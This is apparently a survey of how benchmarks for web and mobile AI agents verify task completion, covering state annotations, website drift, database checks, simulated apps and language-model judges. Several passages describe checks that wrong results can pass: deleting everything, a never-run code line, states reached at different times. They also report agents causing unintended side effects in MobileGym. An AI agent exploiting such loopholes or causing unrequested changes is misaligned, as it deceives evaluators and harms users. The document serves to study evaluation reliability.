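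A better check compares the value separately from the wording. The program can extract the date, convert "12 June" and "June 12" to the same format, and require the two dates to be equal. It then needs to check similarity only for the rest of the text. The annotator has to specify which part is the value, which takes more work than attaching `fuzzy` to a box.

A fuzzy matcher can itself go out of date. WebArena's websites are fixed copies, but some of its checks used a version of GPT-4 that is now deprecated to compare answers. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) replaced it with GPT-4o. *Back to Basics* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena in which 43 of the 154 tasks need such a comparison. The same answer could therefore pass in one paper and fail in the other, even though the websites are the same.

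### Redesigns and renamed elements

A redesign can break any mark that identifies an element by its recorded attributes or position, such as `exact` or `click`. An update that renames an activity also breaks the activity marks that use the old name, so every task that requires that name fails.

These errors are mostly false negatives, but `exclude` can produce false positives. If the annotator excluded an element labelled "Extended warranty" and the shop later renames it "Protection plan", an agent that adds one to the cart passes the check.

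Im and colleagues point out that app changes can break a check without warning. The program records a failed run, as it would if the agent had made a mistake, so someone has to investigate the failures to find out that the check is broken.

Testers can delay the problem by keeping the same version of every app. Chai and colleagues warn that their tasks and checking functions are specific to certain app versions and may give different results on others. But an old version of an app still displays whatever its server sends, and the server may eventually stop supporting it. Testers also can't install an old version of a public website. In the end, someone has to annotate the changed screens again.

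### Pop-ups and screens that are still loading

A pop-up can hide the decisive element just after the agent has finished. Chai and colleagues give this as one reason their hand-written functions misjudge runs. An `exact` or `fuzzy` mark then fails because the program can't find the element, and an `exclude` mark may pass for the same reason.

LlamaTouch is less vulnerable to pop-ups than a check of only the final screen, because it accepts a match from any screen in the execution trace. This doesn't help when the result appears only on the last screen and a pop-up covers it. The test program could close the pop-up and record another screen before running the check, but it would have to recognise which pop-ups are safe to close. If the app is asking the agent to confirm a deletion, closing the pop-up could complete the task or cancel it.

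Slow loading also makes the checks unreliable. If the testbed saves the last screen before the result appears, the check fails a finished run. A check that an item is absent can also pass simply because the item hasn't loaded yet.

The program can reduce these errors by recording the screen repeatedly until two successive view hierarchies match. It also needs a time limit, since a page with a live score or a rotating advertisement may never stop changing. Chai and colleagues include a "wait" action that helps agents avoid acting before a screen has loaded, but an agent that judges its task finished has no reason to use it.

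*Fara-7B* (2025), a paper on a small computer-use model, describes restarting a run in a fresh browser when the connection drops or a page times out. A run that ends with a wrong answer or uses up its allowed steps doesn't get a second attempt. Retrying those runs too would raise the agent's score by giving it extra chances at hard tasks.

### Pages that share a name or can't be read

When an app shows several pages under one activity name, an activity mark can match the wrong page, causing a false positive unless another mark rejects the screen. Comparing whole screens instead can cause false negatives on pages whose content changes, such as a news app's front page.

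Websites have the same problem when they replace the content of a page without loading a new one. Kwon and Lee measured how much the page changed after each action in Mind2Web's recordings that stayed on the same page. About half of these actions changed nothing, but 2.5 per cent changed more than 90 per cent of the page's elements. They attribute the large changes to single-page applications, which swap content within one page. If such a site doesn't also update its address, checking the address can't distinguish the old content from the new.

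In other cases the program can't read the page at all, as Zhang and colleagues found with some apps that show web pages through WebView. Without a view hierarchy, an `exact` mark has nothing to match, so every finished run fails, while an `exclude` mark could pass every run. LlamaTouch's comparison of whole screens also needs the view hierarchy, so it doesn't help.

Web content on a phone can sometimes be read, as the marks for the Best Buy task show, but reading it can also be a problem on other devices. Kwon and Lee note that a website's element tree is less informative when the site draws its content on a canvas, which the browser treats as a picture, or uses markup that doesn't describe what the elements are for.

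Zhang and colleagues suggest using optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from the screenshot, or comparing the screenshots themselves. Chai and colleagues already use OCR when the interface tree lacks the text they need. OCR could find "Your cart is empty" in a WebView, but it can't read an attribute such as whether a switch is on. It may also misread a digit, which would make an exact comparison of prices or dates fail.

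### Accounts, regions and dates

Two agents can see different pages even if they start the same task at the same moment. A shop may ask a new customer for an address but take a returning customer straight to payment, so a check that requires the address form will fail a correct run from the returning customer's account. Testers can deal with this by giving every agent an identical account and restoring it after each run, if the service allows it.

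Pan and colleagues measured the effect of location by running the same GPT-3.5 agent from servers in three countries, always on Windows with Chrome. The table gives the agent's results on their 104 test tasks.

| Server location | Tasks finished (%) | Key nodes reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 40.2 |
| Singapore | 21.2 | 42.3 |
| United Kingdom | 8.65 | 23.6 |

The difference between the United States and Singapore may be due to chance, since switching from Chrome to Firefox on the American server changed the success rate by almost as much, from 16.5 to 20.2 per cent. The British result is harder to attribute to chance because the share of key nodes reached also fell by more than 16 percentage points.

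These figures don't show how much of the fall came from the agent and how much from the check. A website might have blocked the agent or confused it with a different layout. It might also have redirected the agent to a British address that the key node didn't accept, so the agent could have finished the task and still failed the check. Pan and colleagues recommend using servers in the United States or Singapore. Using one location makes agents easier to compare but doesn't make the checks valid elsewhere.

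Dates cause a different kind of failure. When an instruction asks for a booking on a day that has passed, no agent can complete the task. The check correctly fails every run, but the benchmark then counts those failures against the agent. Pan and colleagues left out such tasks for this reason. Chai and colleagues instead generate the dates when the test runs, so that the agent can always select them.

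### How quickly tasks go out of date

There are few direct measurements of these effects. Important changes to websites usually happen over long periods, so a researcher would have to repeat the same experiment many times to measure them (*TimeWarp*, 2026). Most of the available figures come from people who wanted to reuse an old benchmark and first had to check which tasks still worked.

Pan et al. and Xue et al. both did this for Mind2Web (2023). The developers of Fara-7B, among others, did it for WebVoyager, a 2024 set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026), which describes a training method, also did it for WebVoyager.

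| Benchmark | Source | Year | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Pan and colleagues | 2024 | 96 of 780 tasks had expired (12%) |
| Mind2Web | Xue and colleagues | 2025 | 47% of 650 tasks were invalid or had outdated recordings |
| WebVoyager | *Fara-7B* | 2025 | About 48 tasks were impossible, and another 50 needed new dates |
| WebVoyager | *RMSWeb* | 2026 | 55 tasks were outdated, and new dates could not repair them |
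| WebVoyager | *Back to Basics* | 2026 | 107 tasks were impossible or blocked |
| Online-Mind2Web | *Back to Basics* | 2026 | 20 of 300 tasks were impossible or blocked |

The two Mind2Web figures were calculated differently, so they don't show that the share of broken tasks rose from 12 to 47 per cent in a year. Pan and colleagues left out tasks with dates, which expire soonest, and counted only tasks that no longer worked. Xue and colleagues also counted tasks that an agent could still finish but whose recorded route had changed.

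State annotations should last longer than recorded routes, because a changed step matters only if it affects a marked state. But an annotation can fail even when the task can still be completed. WebVoyager uses a language model as its judge and has no annotated states, so its figures don't include this kind of failure and probably understate the decay of a benchmark that relies on essential states.

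Some of the figures may also count difficult tasks as impossible. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) examined the 55 tasks that the developers of Browser Use, a browser agent, had removed as impossible, and concluded that many were difficult but possible. *RMSWeb* took its 55 exclusions from Browser Use's selection, so they are apparently the same tasks.

Excluding tasks can change a score considerably. An agent that finished 400 WebVoyager tasks, none of which any of these papers excluded, would score 62 per cent on the original 643 tasks, 68 per cent on the 588 in *RMSWeb* and 75 per cent on the 536 in *Back to Basics*.

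Rewriting the tasks can have the same effect. *Emergence WebVoyager* describes how Skyvern, another developer of web agents, changed a task from finding a recipe with five stars to finding one with at least 4.5, which gave the task many more correct answers. The paper argues that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate all earlier scores.

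### Replaying recordings to find broken checks

Pan and colleagues built such maintenance into WebCanvas. For each recorded step, they store the action type and the element's path, value and coordinates. A program periodically repeats these steps on the live website, finding the current elements that correspond to the recorded ones. It reports any step that no longer works and any key node that no longer matches, and a person then checks and repairs the task.

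In three months, this procedure led to 18 repairs among the 542 tasks. Pan and colleagues deleted seven tasks that had expired and re-annotated 11 whose recorded route had changed. Each repair took about half as much human work as the original annotation.

If that rate continued, a year of repairs would take as much work as annotating 36 new tasks, or about 7 per cent of the original effort. That seems manageable, although the estimate doesn't include the time people spend checking tasks that turn out to be fine. About 13 per cent of the tasks would be broken after a year without repairs, but repairs every three months would keep the average below 2 per cent if the replay found every problem.

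But a replay tests only the recorded route. Suppose a website adds a shortcut that bypasses one of the key nodes. The replay still succeeds on the old route, but the check would fail an agent that took the shortcut. Steam might also add a confirmation page after the button that puts a game's extras in the cart. The replay would still press the button and match the key node, although the extras would no longer reach the cart. A successful replay therefore shows that an agent can still reach the key nodes, but not that reaching them is still necessary or sufficient to finish the task.

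Other benchmarks rely more on people. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose reference data come from websites, and its authors promise to check them by hand regularly. They also plan to archive every earlier version so readers can still interpret old scores. Xue and colleagues promise to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark the same size, but scores are strictly comparable only within the same version.

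When tasks can't be kept stable, researchers can at least test all agents under the same conditions. *RMSWeb* describes running every model within the same period, and *Fara-7B* averages three runs. These precautions make comparisons fairer, but a broken key node causes finished runs to be marked as failures in every repetition, so averaging can't remove that error.

### What annotators can do in advance

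WebCanvas prefers page addresses to element paths, which protects its checks against changes in layout. But Xue and colleagues warn that strict rules also break when a site changes its addresses, and they therefore consider key nodes unreliable over time. An include match helps only if the part of the address it requires stays the same. Preferring addresses doesn't help in phone apps that show none.

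Another remedy is to annotate only stable elements. Annotators can find these by recording the task on two days or from two accounts and keeping only what is the same in both recordings. This reduces false negatives, but the changing elements may be the ones that matter. If the annotator of the Expedia task leaves out the price because it changes, the check may pass an agent that ignored the budget. Chai and colleagues test each checking function on three correct runs and three wrong ones. The wrong runs can reveal that a check has become too lenient.

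Generating dates at run time works well for bookings, as long as the instruction and the check use the same date. LlamaTouch's annotations would need placeholders for the dates, since their values come from the recording. The tester should also give every agent the same date, because one night may have hundreds of free rooms and another none.

Annotators can also provide alternative sets of states, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for different routes. A run passes if it reaches every state in any one set. One set could describe the old layout and another the new one, or each region could have its own. Adding a set can only let more runs pass, so it can remove false negatives but may add false positives. The number of sets also grows quickly, since two layouts, three regions and two types of account could require twelve.

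Annotators can avoid much of this work by choosing tasks that don't depend on a particular website. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) consists mostly of tasks in which agents find information from sources they choose, and it checks only the information they return, so redesigns affect it less. This approach doesn't suit tasks that change a particular account, such as emptying a cart.

Scheduled re-validation catches some of what these precautions miss, but only after the change has happened. If a shop starts testing a new checkout page on a tenth of its visitors, the replay may load the old page while an agent gets the new one. An unfamiliar pop-up can also appear in one run and never again.

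None of these remedies gives the program access to an unreadable page or gets an agent into a website that blocks it. In *WebFovea*'s tests, 16 of the 100 tasks used sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach, and *TimeWarp* predicts that websites will probably tighten their measures against automated visitors. Annotators also can't determine in advance a result that depends on the facts at the time, such as which mouse is cheapest today. A tester who runs a simulated copy of the shop can fix the prices, but on the live site the check has to retrieve the current ones.

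## Checking stored data instead of the screen

An app's screen can differ from the data stored on the phone. When an agent edits a note, the new text appears as the agent types, but the file may keep the old text until the app saves it. A screen check could pass this run even if the app then discards the edit. A screen check can also miss a finished task. When an agent exports a playlist, the phone stores the file, but the agent may never open the folder that contains it, so no screenshot shows the file.

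A program can avoid both problems by reading stored state (files, databases and settings) instead of the screen. LlamaTouch does this only for the list of installed apps. The AndroidWorld benchmark, which covers 20 Android apps, relies mainly on stored state.

### How AndroidWorld checks a task

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2025) gives each task its own code for preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up. The tasks run on an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and fixed app versions. Before each task, AndroidWorld sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so "this week" always means the same week and the dates in the instructions never go out of date.

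One task is to send a text message with the app Simple SMS Messenger. The program picks a new number and message at random each time, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Step | What happens in the text-message task |
|---|---|
| Choose the parameters | The program picks the number 555 0142 and the message "The meeting is at ten" |
| Set the starting state | It clears the phone's message database, `mmssms.db` |
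| Let the agent act | The agent receives the instruction and operates the phone until it stops |
| Query the stored state | The program reads the messages in `mmssms.db` and looks for one with the number 555 0142 and the text "The meeting is at ten" |
| Clean up | It clears the database again |

Clearing the database first ensures that a message from an earlier run can't satisfy the check. The check doesn't depend on the agent's route, the app's layout, or whether a pop-up covers the conversation. The program reads the database only at the end, so a result that the agent achieved and then undid doesn't count.

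For other tasks, the program creates the data that the agent must change. In one, it writes a note for the app Markor, works out what the note should contain after the requested edit, and compares that with the saved file. In another, the agent must make a playlist in the media player VLC, and the program queries a database to check that the playlist has exactly the right files in the right order.

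Some checks are less strict. According to the published pseudocode, the text-message check tests only that the right message exists, so an agent that also texted a stranger would pass. When the task is to delete a file or calendar event, the program adds other items that the agent should keep, but the abbreviated checks in the paper test only that the target is gone. Unless the full code also checks for the other items, an agent that deleted everything would pass.

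Controlling the data also helps check the agent's answers to questions. For a question about which events the user has on a certain date, the program adds some events on that date and others on different dates. The events it added on that date are the correct answer, so it doesn't have to look the answer up in the app.

A few tasks leave no useful stored data to query. One is to fill in a new contact without saving it, and another is to start the stopwatch. For these tasks, AndroidWorld checks the elements on the screen.

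Rawles and colleagues also ran their agent on a Pixel 5 with Android 12, where the layout differs. The agent completed 28.4 per cent of the tasks, within the 26.3 to 33.2 per cent they measured on the main setup with different random parameters. The new layout therefore doesn't seem to have broken many checks, although the experiment didn't test the checks separately.

### Choosing what to read in each app

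Apps store data in different ways, so a tester who wants to run the same task in several apps needs a separate query for each. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in AnyAppBench, which has 100 task templates in ten categories and 52 apps, making 520 task-app pairs. Each pair has its own verifier, a program that reads the final state and decides whether the run succeeded.

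One template asks the agent to set an alarm for 6 pm. In every clock app, the condition is an enabled alarm at that time. The verifier can read the alarm from stored data in two of the apps but has to read it from the screen in the others.

Tran and colleagues label each template by the evidence its verifiers use. A hybrid verifier combines stored data with the screen, or uses one or the other depending on the app.

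| Category | Stored data | Screen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| File manager | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Calendar | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Finance | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Notes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Maps | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Contacts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| To-do lists | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Music | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 56 | 28 | 16 |

In most of the screen-based templates, the agent has to find something, such as the tasks due next week. Others involve a temporary condition, such as a running stopwatch. Whether a check needs the screen also depends on what the app saves. Verifiers can find a draft text message in stored data, but for a draft contact they also need the screen. The benchmark is built around stored data, but pop-ups and redesigns can still affect its 28 screen-based templates.

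Before accepting a pair, Tran and colleagues confirmed that its setup and verifier ran from start to finish and that a person could complete the task with the agent's six basic actions. If they also ran the verifier on the person's attempt, this should expose a verifier that rejects the usual correct route, but not one that rejects an unusual correct route or accepts a wrong result.

Annotators reviewed 559 failed runs and attributed 62 of them, or 11 per cent, to the environment or the verifier. This group includes app crashes, network failures and suspected verifier errors. Tran and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses. They warn that confirming a verifier's correctness requires a separate audit of the stored and on-screen evidence, and they report no such audit. The annotators also saw only failures, so their labels don't cover runs that passed by mistake.

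In AnyAppBench's main result, eleven agents averaged 38.7 per cent on the apps from AndroidWorld and 27.3 per cent on new apps of the same kinds. Tran and colleagues conclude that agents' skills don't transfer reliably between apps. That is plausible, but without an audit, we can't rule out that the verifiers for the 41 new apps reject more correct runs than those for the 11 older ones, which would explain part of the 11-point gap.

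### Results that need interpretation

A simple query of stored data can confirm that a picture exists, but not that it shows a rectangle inside a circle. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses programs to check the stored state where that is enough, and a vision-language model to judge tasks that require recognising an image or understanding text. The model judges 90 of the 149 main tasks, and programs check the other 59.

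The model's share is large because of the tasks Gong and colleagues chose. Agents must explain how to use an app, circle a banana in a photograph, or find the screen where the user can add an expense. Several tasks require the agent to leave its drawing open, so there may be no saved file to inspect. In others, the agent should refuse. For example, when the user asks for a black theme in an app that doesn't offer one, the settings should stay the same, but unchanged settings don't show whether the agent explained the problem.

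Short factual answers are a borderline case. Gong and colleagues let the model accept "Expense" when the app's name is "Pro Expense", but tell it to reject an answer that also lists other apps. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids model judges in its benchmark, GMA. The instructions specify the answer's format, and a program accepts only answers that follow it exactly. The same answer always gets the same verdict, but an agent fails if it finds the right answer and formats it wrongly.

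*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent enter its answer in a form on the phone. Each field has a type, such as text, number or a choice from a list, and the program can allow a tolerance for numbers. The form prevents a common error of text matching, accepting a long, rambling reply because it contains the right words. It also adds a step that a real user wouldn't ask for, and Wu and colleagues allow 15 extra actions to complete it.

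### The access and code this requires

AndroidWorld's program reads the message database from a part of the phone that ordinary users can't access. On an emulator, the tester can get administrator rights to read it. This is much harder on a normal phone with commercial apps, and the record that shows whether the task was done, such as a bank balance or an order, is often on the company's server. Wu and colleagues describe the state of such apps as unreadable from outside. It is also hard to reset, because the data is spread across the phone and remote services.

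Rawles and colleagues therefore use Android's own apps and open-source apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone. They argue that open-source apps are often harder tests than popular ones because their interfaces are less polished and offer fewer shortcuts. But AnyAppBench's results suggest that an agent that does well in these apps may still struggle in others.

Even emulators differ in what they support. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on AndroidWorld using cloud emulators. The team had to adapt the setup code to work without administrator rights, and they ran 29 of the 116 tasks on real phones or the standard emulator. These tasks needed features such as text messaging, a camera or an adjustable clock.

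The checks also take work to write. AndroidWorld's code averages about 150 lines per task. Some of it is reusable, because a function that checks for a file works for a note, a recording or a drawing. Queries to an app's own database are harder to reuse. Generating the checks automatically would save work, but in a test by *VeriCUA* (2026), generated checks gave the wrong result on 17.6 per cent of AndroidWorld runs.

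App updates can break stored-state checks too. If a new version of an app renames a table in its database, the query fails even if the screen looks the same.

### Simulated apps with fixed content

Testers can cover shopping, banking or food delivery by building copies of the apps and controlling all of their data, as WebArena did for websites. MobileGym has 12 simulated everyday apps and 16 system apps, all running in a web browser. The agent sees only screenshots, but the test program can read and change the entire state, which is stored as structured text. The program can also restore any starting state exactly, and the agent can make a payment or delete an account without real consequences.

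Full access also makes side effects visible. MobileGym compares the complete state before and after each run. It checks that the requested changes were made and reports any other change as an unexpected side effect. Across nine agents, between 4.7 and 14.5 per cent of runs had at least one unexpected side effect.

Agents with fairly similar success rates can have very different side-effect rates. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro finished 52.0 per cent of the tasks and caused side effects in 4.7 per cent of runs, while Qwen3.6-Plus finished 45.7 per cent and caused them in 14.5 per cent. A check of only the requested result would miss this threefold difference. The task's author still has to specify which changes are acceptable, or the comparison could report harmless ones, such as a new entry in a search history.

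Zhu and colleagues took a less artificial approach in GMA. They adapted seven working open-source apps, including a shop, a food delivery service and a travel agency, and ran the servers themselves with no connection to live services. The phone and the server store data separately, so if the tester restores only the phone, an order from the previous run remains on the server. GMA therefore also resets the servers, clears cached data, ends old login sessions and loads the task's data before each run.

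Fixed content removes many of the problems that make live apps hard to test. In a simulated shop, the cheapest mouse stays the cheapest until the tester changes the prices. But an agent that succeeds there hasn't faced everything that might happen in a real shop. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that MobileGym doesn't reproduce live recommendations, fraud checks, sudden delays or changes in a company's policies unless someone models them explicitly. Its apps also cover only the main functions of the originals, and some icons and layout details differ.

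Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in the simulator and then tested it in real apps on a phone. Training raised its success rate on 59 tasks from 33.9 to 76.7 per cent in the simulator and from 32.2 to 72.9 per cent on the phone.

However, Wu and colleagues selected the 59 tasks mainly from those the model could complete in the simulator at least some of the time, before or after training, so they were not a random sample. They left out eight tasks that involved irreversible actions or account data they couldn't reproduce. Of the 189 tasks that the model nearly always failed in the simulator, they tried 15 on the phone, and the model failed all of them. The close match therefore applies to fairly manageable tasks and provides little evidence about the risky ones for which a simulator is most useful.

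They also could not access the stored state on the real phone. They used a model to judge the runs, then reviewed all 118 verdicts by hand and found 12 errors.

### Errors in the checking programs

A program that reads a database gives the same result every time, but the result can be wrong. Earlier audits found that the checks in OSWorld and AndroidWorld had rejected some correct runs. Rawles and colleagues had six programmers look for bugs in AndroidWorld during development, and they found and fixed more than 30.

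Some errors come from the wording of the task. One AndroidWorld task asks about the first calendar event after a given time, and Favreau and colleagues found that an agent can pass it only by counting an event at exactly that time as "after" it. In another task, one set of random parameters produced an ambiguous instruction. They also classified 105 failures of a simple agent and attributed 6 to the environment or the checking program.

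Favreau and colleagues' final agent passed every AndroidWorld task at least once in three attempts, and succeeded in 98.0 per cent of all attempts. This shows that every check can be passed, but not that the checks reject wrong results. The score may partly reflect how well the agent fits AndroidWorld's conventions. They developed it on other random versions of the same tasks, and one of its rules is to include items exactly at a limit unless the instruction says "strictly". They concede that their changes may favour this benchmark.

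Testers rarely investigate a pass, so wrong results that are accepted are harder to notice than correct results that are rejected. *Veritas* (2026) tested checking programs on results known to be right or wrong. It covered six benchmarks for AI agents, not specifically phone tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which includes data analysis, 27 of 82 tasks had a program that accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One program searched an analysis script for five text patterns, and a script could pass with a single line of code that never runs. Another, for a task on option pricing, never checked one of the required outputs.

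The audit deliberately looked for weaknesses, so 27 in 82 doesn't measure how often these programs misjudge ordinary runs. The method would also suit phone benchmarks, and it doesn't require an agent. A tester who can write to the message database can insert a message with the right text but the wrong phone number, or the right message along with an unwanted one, and see whether the check rejects the result.

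## Having a language model decide whether the states were reached

A language model can judge whether a state was reached from a description in ordinary words and a few screenshots. If an annotator writes "the shopping cart is empty", the model can accept a page that displays "There is nothing in your basket". A program that compares elements must be given the exact text or attribute to look for, and a program that reads stored data needs access to the device.

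Having a language model decide whether the states were reached saves annotation work and makes the check less sensitive to interface redesigns. But the model can miss a wrong date or count a state as reached when it never occurred, and its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

### A3's sliding window

Chai and colleagues added model judges to A3, their benchmark of live Android apps, because checking functions took a long time to write by hand and were often too strict. Their 2025 preprint describes three ways to use a model.

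The simplest method gives the model only the last screenshot and its interface tree. That is enough for a task such as opening CNN's notification page, but not when the evidence was on an earlier screen, so ProBench also gives its judge a list of actions. Another method merges all the screenshots into one image. This works for runs of fewer than six screens, but in longer runs the screenshots become so small that the model misreads them and reports things that aren't there.

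The most thorough method uses essential states:

1. A person or GPT-4o writes the states as short sentences. For the task "Open Gmail and select the 'Draft' folder", they are "Gmail is opened" and "Draft folder is selected".
2. A program takes a window of several consecutive screens and sends the model their screenshots, their interface trees and the list of states.
3. The model returns the states that were achieved in that window. If the task asks a question, it also judges the agent's answer.
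4. The window moves along the trace until it reaches the last screen, and the program collects every state that the model has returned.
5. The run passes if the collection contains all the states.

The model returns a set of states for each window, and the run passes if the union of these sets equals the set of essential states. The agent can reach the states in any order, for example when setting the filters for a rental car.

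Taking the union makes the check lenient. A state that is visible in three windows has three chances to be recognised. If the model recognises it 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it misses the state in all three windows less than 1 per cent of the time. But each window also gives the model another chance to credit a state that never occurred. If it does so in 2 per cent of windows, a run with ten windows has an 18 per cent chance of getting credit for that state.

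A run can also pass when the states were true only at different times. One of A3's example tasks is to search Booking.com for a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on 20 February for two adults. Its list has seven states, including "Departure date is set to Feb 20" and "Number of adults is set to 2". Suppose an agent searches for one adult on 20 February, then changes the search to two adults on 21 February. Every state was true at some point, so the run passes, although the agent never made the search the user wanted. The annotator can prevent this by putting both conditions in one state, such as "Results are displayed for two adults on 20 February".

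Chai and colleagues checked the lists that GPT-4o wrote for 30 tasks, ten at each level of difficulty, and found no errors. This sample is too small to show that errors are rare. If one list in ten contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 4 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 12 per cent.

### How often A3's judges were right

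On 50 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 86 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80 per cent. The best and worst models differ by only three tasks, which is too few to rank them.

Chai and colleagues report that voting raises accuracy to "a conservative estimate of over 92%". This appears to be a calculation, not a measurement. If the three models make their errors independently, the probability that at least two of them are right is

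0.86 × 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.18 + 0.86 × 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.80 × 0.82 ≈ 0.921

Models that look at the same unclear screenshot will often make the same mistake, so independence is an optimistic assumption.

The preprint's main experiment provides better evidence. Six agents attempted all 201 tasks, and people reviewed the verdicts of both the models and the hand-written functions. Chai and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 93 per cent for the models. Accuracy for individual agents ranges from 93.0 to 95.5 per cent for the models and from 93.0 to 96.0 per cent for the functions. The functions were more accurate than the models for four of the six agents and tied with them on another, although Chai and colleagues conclude that the models' verdicts are closer to human judgement.

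The models passed more runs than the functions. For the agent UI-TARS, the functions passed 34 runs and the models passed 44, but each method made 14 errors. Because the error totals were equal, the ten extra passes mean that the models made five more false positives and five fewer false negatives.

As with LlamaTouch, the accuracy figures look high partly because the agents rarely succeeded. The functions passed only 2.5 per cent of the GPT-4o agent's runs. If that is close to the true success rate, marking every run as failed would have been right about 97 per cent of the time, more often than either check.

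The preprint doesn't break these figures down by method, so they don't show how accurate the sliding window is by itself. They are especially weak evidence of its accuracy on answers that depend on several screens, such as the cheapest night at a hotel. A3 has nine such tasks, and both checks marked every agent as failing all of them.

These results apply only to the 2025 preprint. The 2026 conference version of A3, also by Chai and colleagues, has 100 tasks in 20 apps and makes progressive checking of essential states its main method. Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist* that the conference version's results come from single runs. Since each task is worth one percentage point, differences of a few points between agents may be due to chance.

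### Giving the model a smaller question

A benchmark can use a cheaper check to reject clear failures before calling a model. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 300 single-app tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. For each task, annotators list key pieces of text that the final screen must contain. A program reads the text on the agent's screenshots, starting with the last, and fails the run if no screenshot contains all the key text. Otherwise, GPT-4o examines the screenshots and actions and decides whether the agent completed the task.

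In one task, the agent must open the notification settings and turn on Notification History. The key text is "notification" and "history", which can appear on the page whether the switch is on or off. The text check therefore shows only that the agent probably reached the right page, and the model has to judge whether the switch is on.

A run must pass both checks. The text check can prevent some of the model's false positives, but it can also create false negatives. If the app's wording changes or the program misreads a word, the text check rejects a finished run before the model evaluates it.

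Chen and colleagues compare the verdicts with human judgement using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. SPA-Bench's F1 was 0.926 on the English tasks and 0.884 on the Chinese ones. LlamaTouch's error counts give an F1 of 0.66, but its agents finished 6 per cent of their tasks. If they had finished 30 per cent and the error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.84. SPA-Bench's check may well be better, but most of the difference in F1 could come from how often the agents finished their tasks.

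SPA-Bench also has 40 tasks that involve more than one app. In one, the agent must find a customer service job on LinkedIn and record the company's name in a note. A fixed annotation can't include the name because it depends on which job the agent chooses. A model therefore divides the task into one subtask per app, and a person reviews the division. After the run, another model divides the screenshots in the same way and checks the subtasks in order. It takes the company's name from the LinkedIn screenshots and looks for it in the note.

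The F1 score on these multi-app tasks was 0.845. By the benchmark's count, ten agents completed only 20 of 400 runs. The method depends on dividing the screenshots correctly, since a run counts as a failure if the model can't match them to the expected sequence of apps.

AndroidLens has longer tasks, averaging 26 steps, so Cao and colleagues have GPT-4o check for one milestone at a time. They divide the trace into segments of, for example, ten steps. GPT-4o checks the first segment for the first milestone, and if it isn't there, the program moves on to the next segment. Once the model finds the milestone, it returns the number of the step that completed it, and the search for the next milestone starts from the following step.

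When milestones can come in any order, the program sends the whole group to the model at once, and the model returns the completed ones with a step number for each. The run passes only if the agent reached every milestone in the task.

When milestones are ordered, one wrong step number can make the program miss a later milestone. Suppose an agent checks a schedule at step 6 and sends a message about it at step 8, but the model reports that the schedule check finished at step 9. The program then starts looking for the message at step 10 and misses it. LlamaTouch's program avoids this problem by taking the earliest match. It also allows one screen to match several states, while AndroidLens always moves to the next step after an ordered milestone.

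Requiring every milestone also makes false negatives more likely. If the model recognises each milestone 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes only 86 per cent of finished runs with five milestones. A tester can reduce these errors by combining milestones that appear on the same screen, but the model must then answer a more complicated question.

### Proposing conditions and checking the machine

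All these judges depend on what the agent's screenshots show. *Interactive Reward Agent* describes a judge that can look for more evidence after the run. It reads the task and the first and last screenshots, then proposes the conditions that a finished task must meet. It checks each condition on the machine by reading files and settings, running commands, inspecting documents or operating the interface. If the evidence is unclear, it tries another source.

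For example, an agent updated a spreadsheet with a command, but the spreadsheet program kept displaying the old values. A model that saw only the screenshots judged the task unfinished. The Interactive Reward Agent opened the file and found the new values.

Let y be 1 for a condition that the judge confirms and 0 otherwise. With N conditions, the score is

r = (y1 + y2 + … + yN) / N

and the run passes if r is greater than 0.8. With five conditions, one failure gives exactly 0.8, so the run fails. With six, it gives 0.83, so the run passes. In general, a run can pass with m unmet conditions when N is greater than 5m.

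The same result can therefore pass or fail depending on how finely the judge divides the task. Suppose an agent has to export the first slide of a presentation to the desktop as "res.png" but exports the second slide instead. If the judge divides the requirements into six conditions, and only one covers the slide's content, the run passes despite the wrong picture. The cut-off lets a finished run pass when the judge adds one unnecessary condition, but it also lets a run pass when it fails a necessary one.

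The paper tests the judge on 321 recorded runs in Ubuntu desktop applications. With GPT-5.5 as its model, the judge was correct on 86.9 per cent of them, compared with 78.5 per cent when the same model saw only the first and last screenshots. The judge passed 8 of 169 unfinished runs and failed 34 of 152 finished ones. Most of its errors came from the conditions it proposed, which could be too literal or omit the need to save a change.

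A script for each task supplies the reference label in this test, so the 86.9 per cent measures agreement with the scripts. Some of the tasks come from OSWorld, where people have found scripts that rejected correct work. If the judge passed a correct run that the script had rejected, the test would count it as a false positive.

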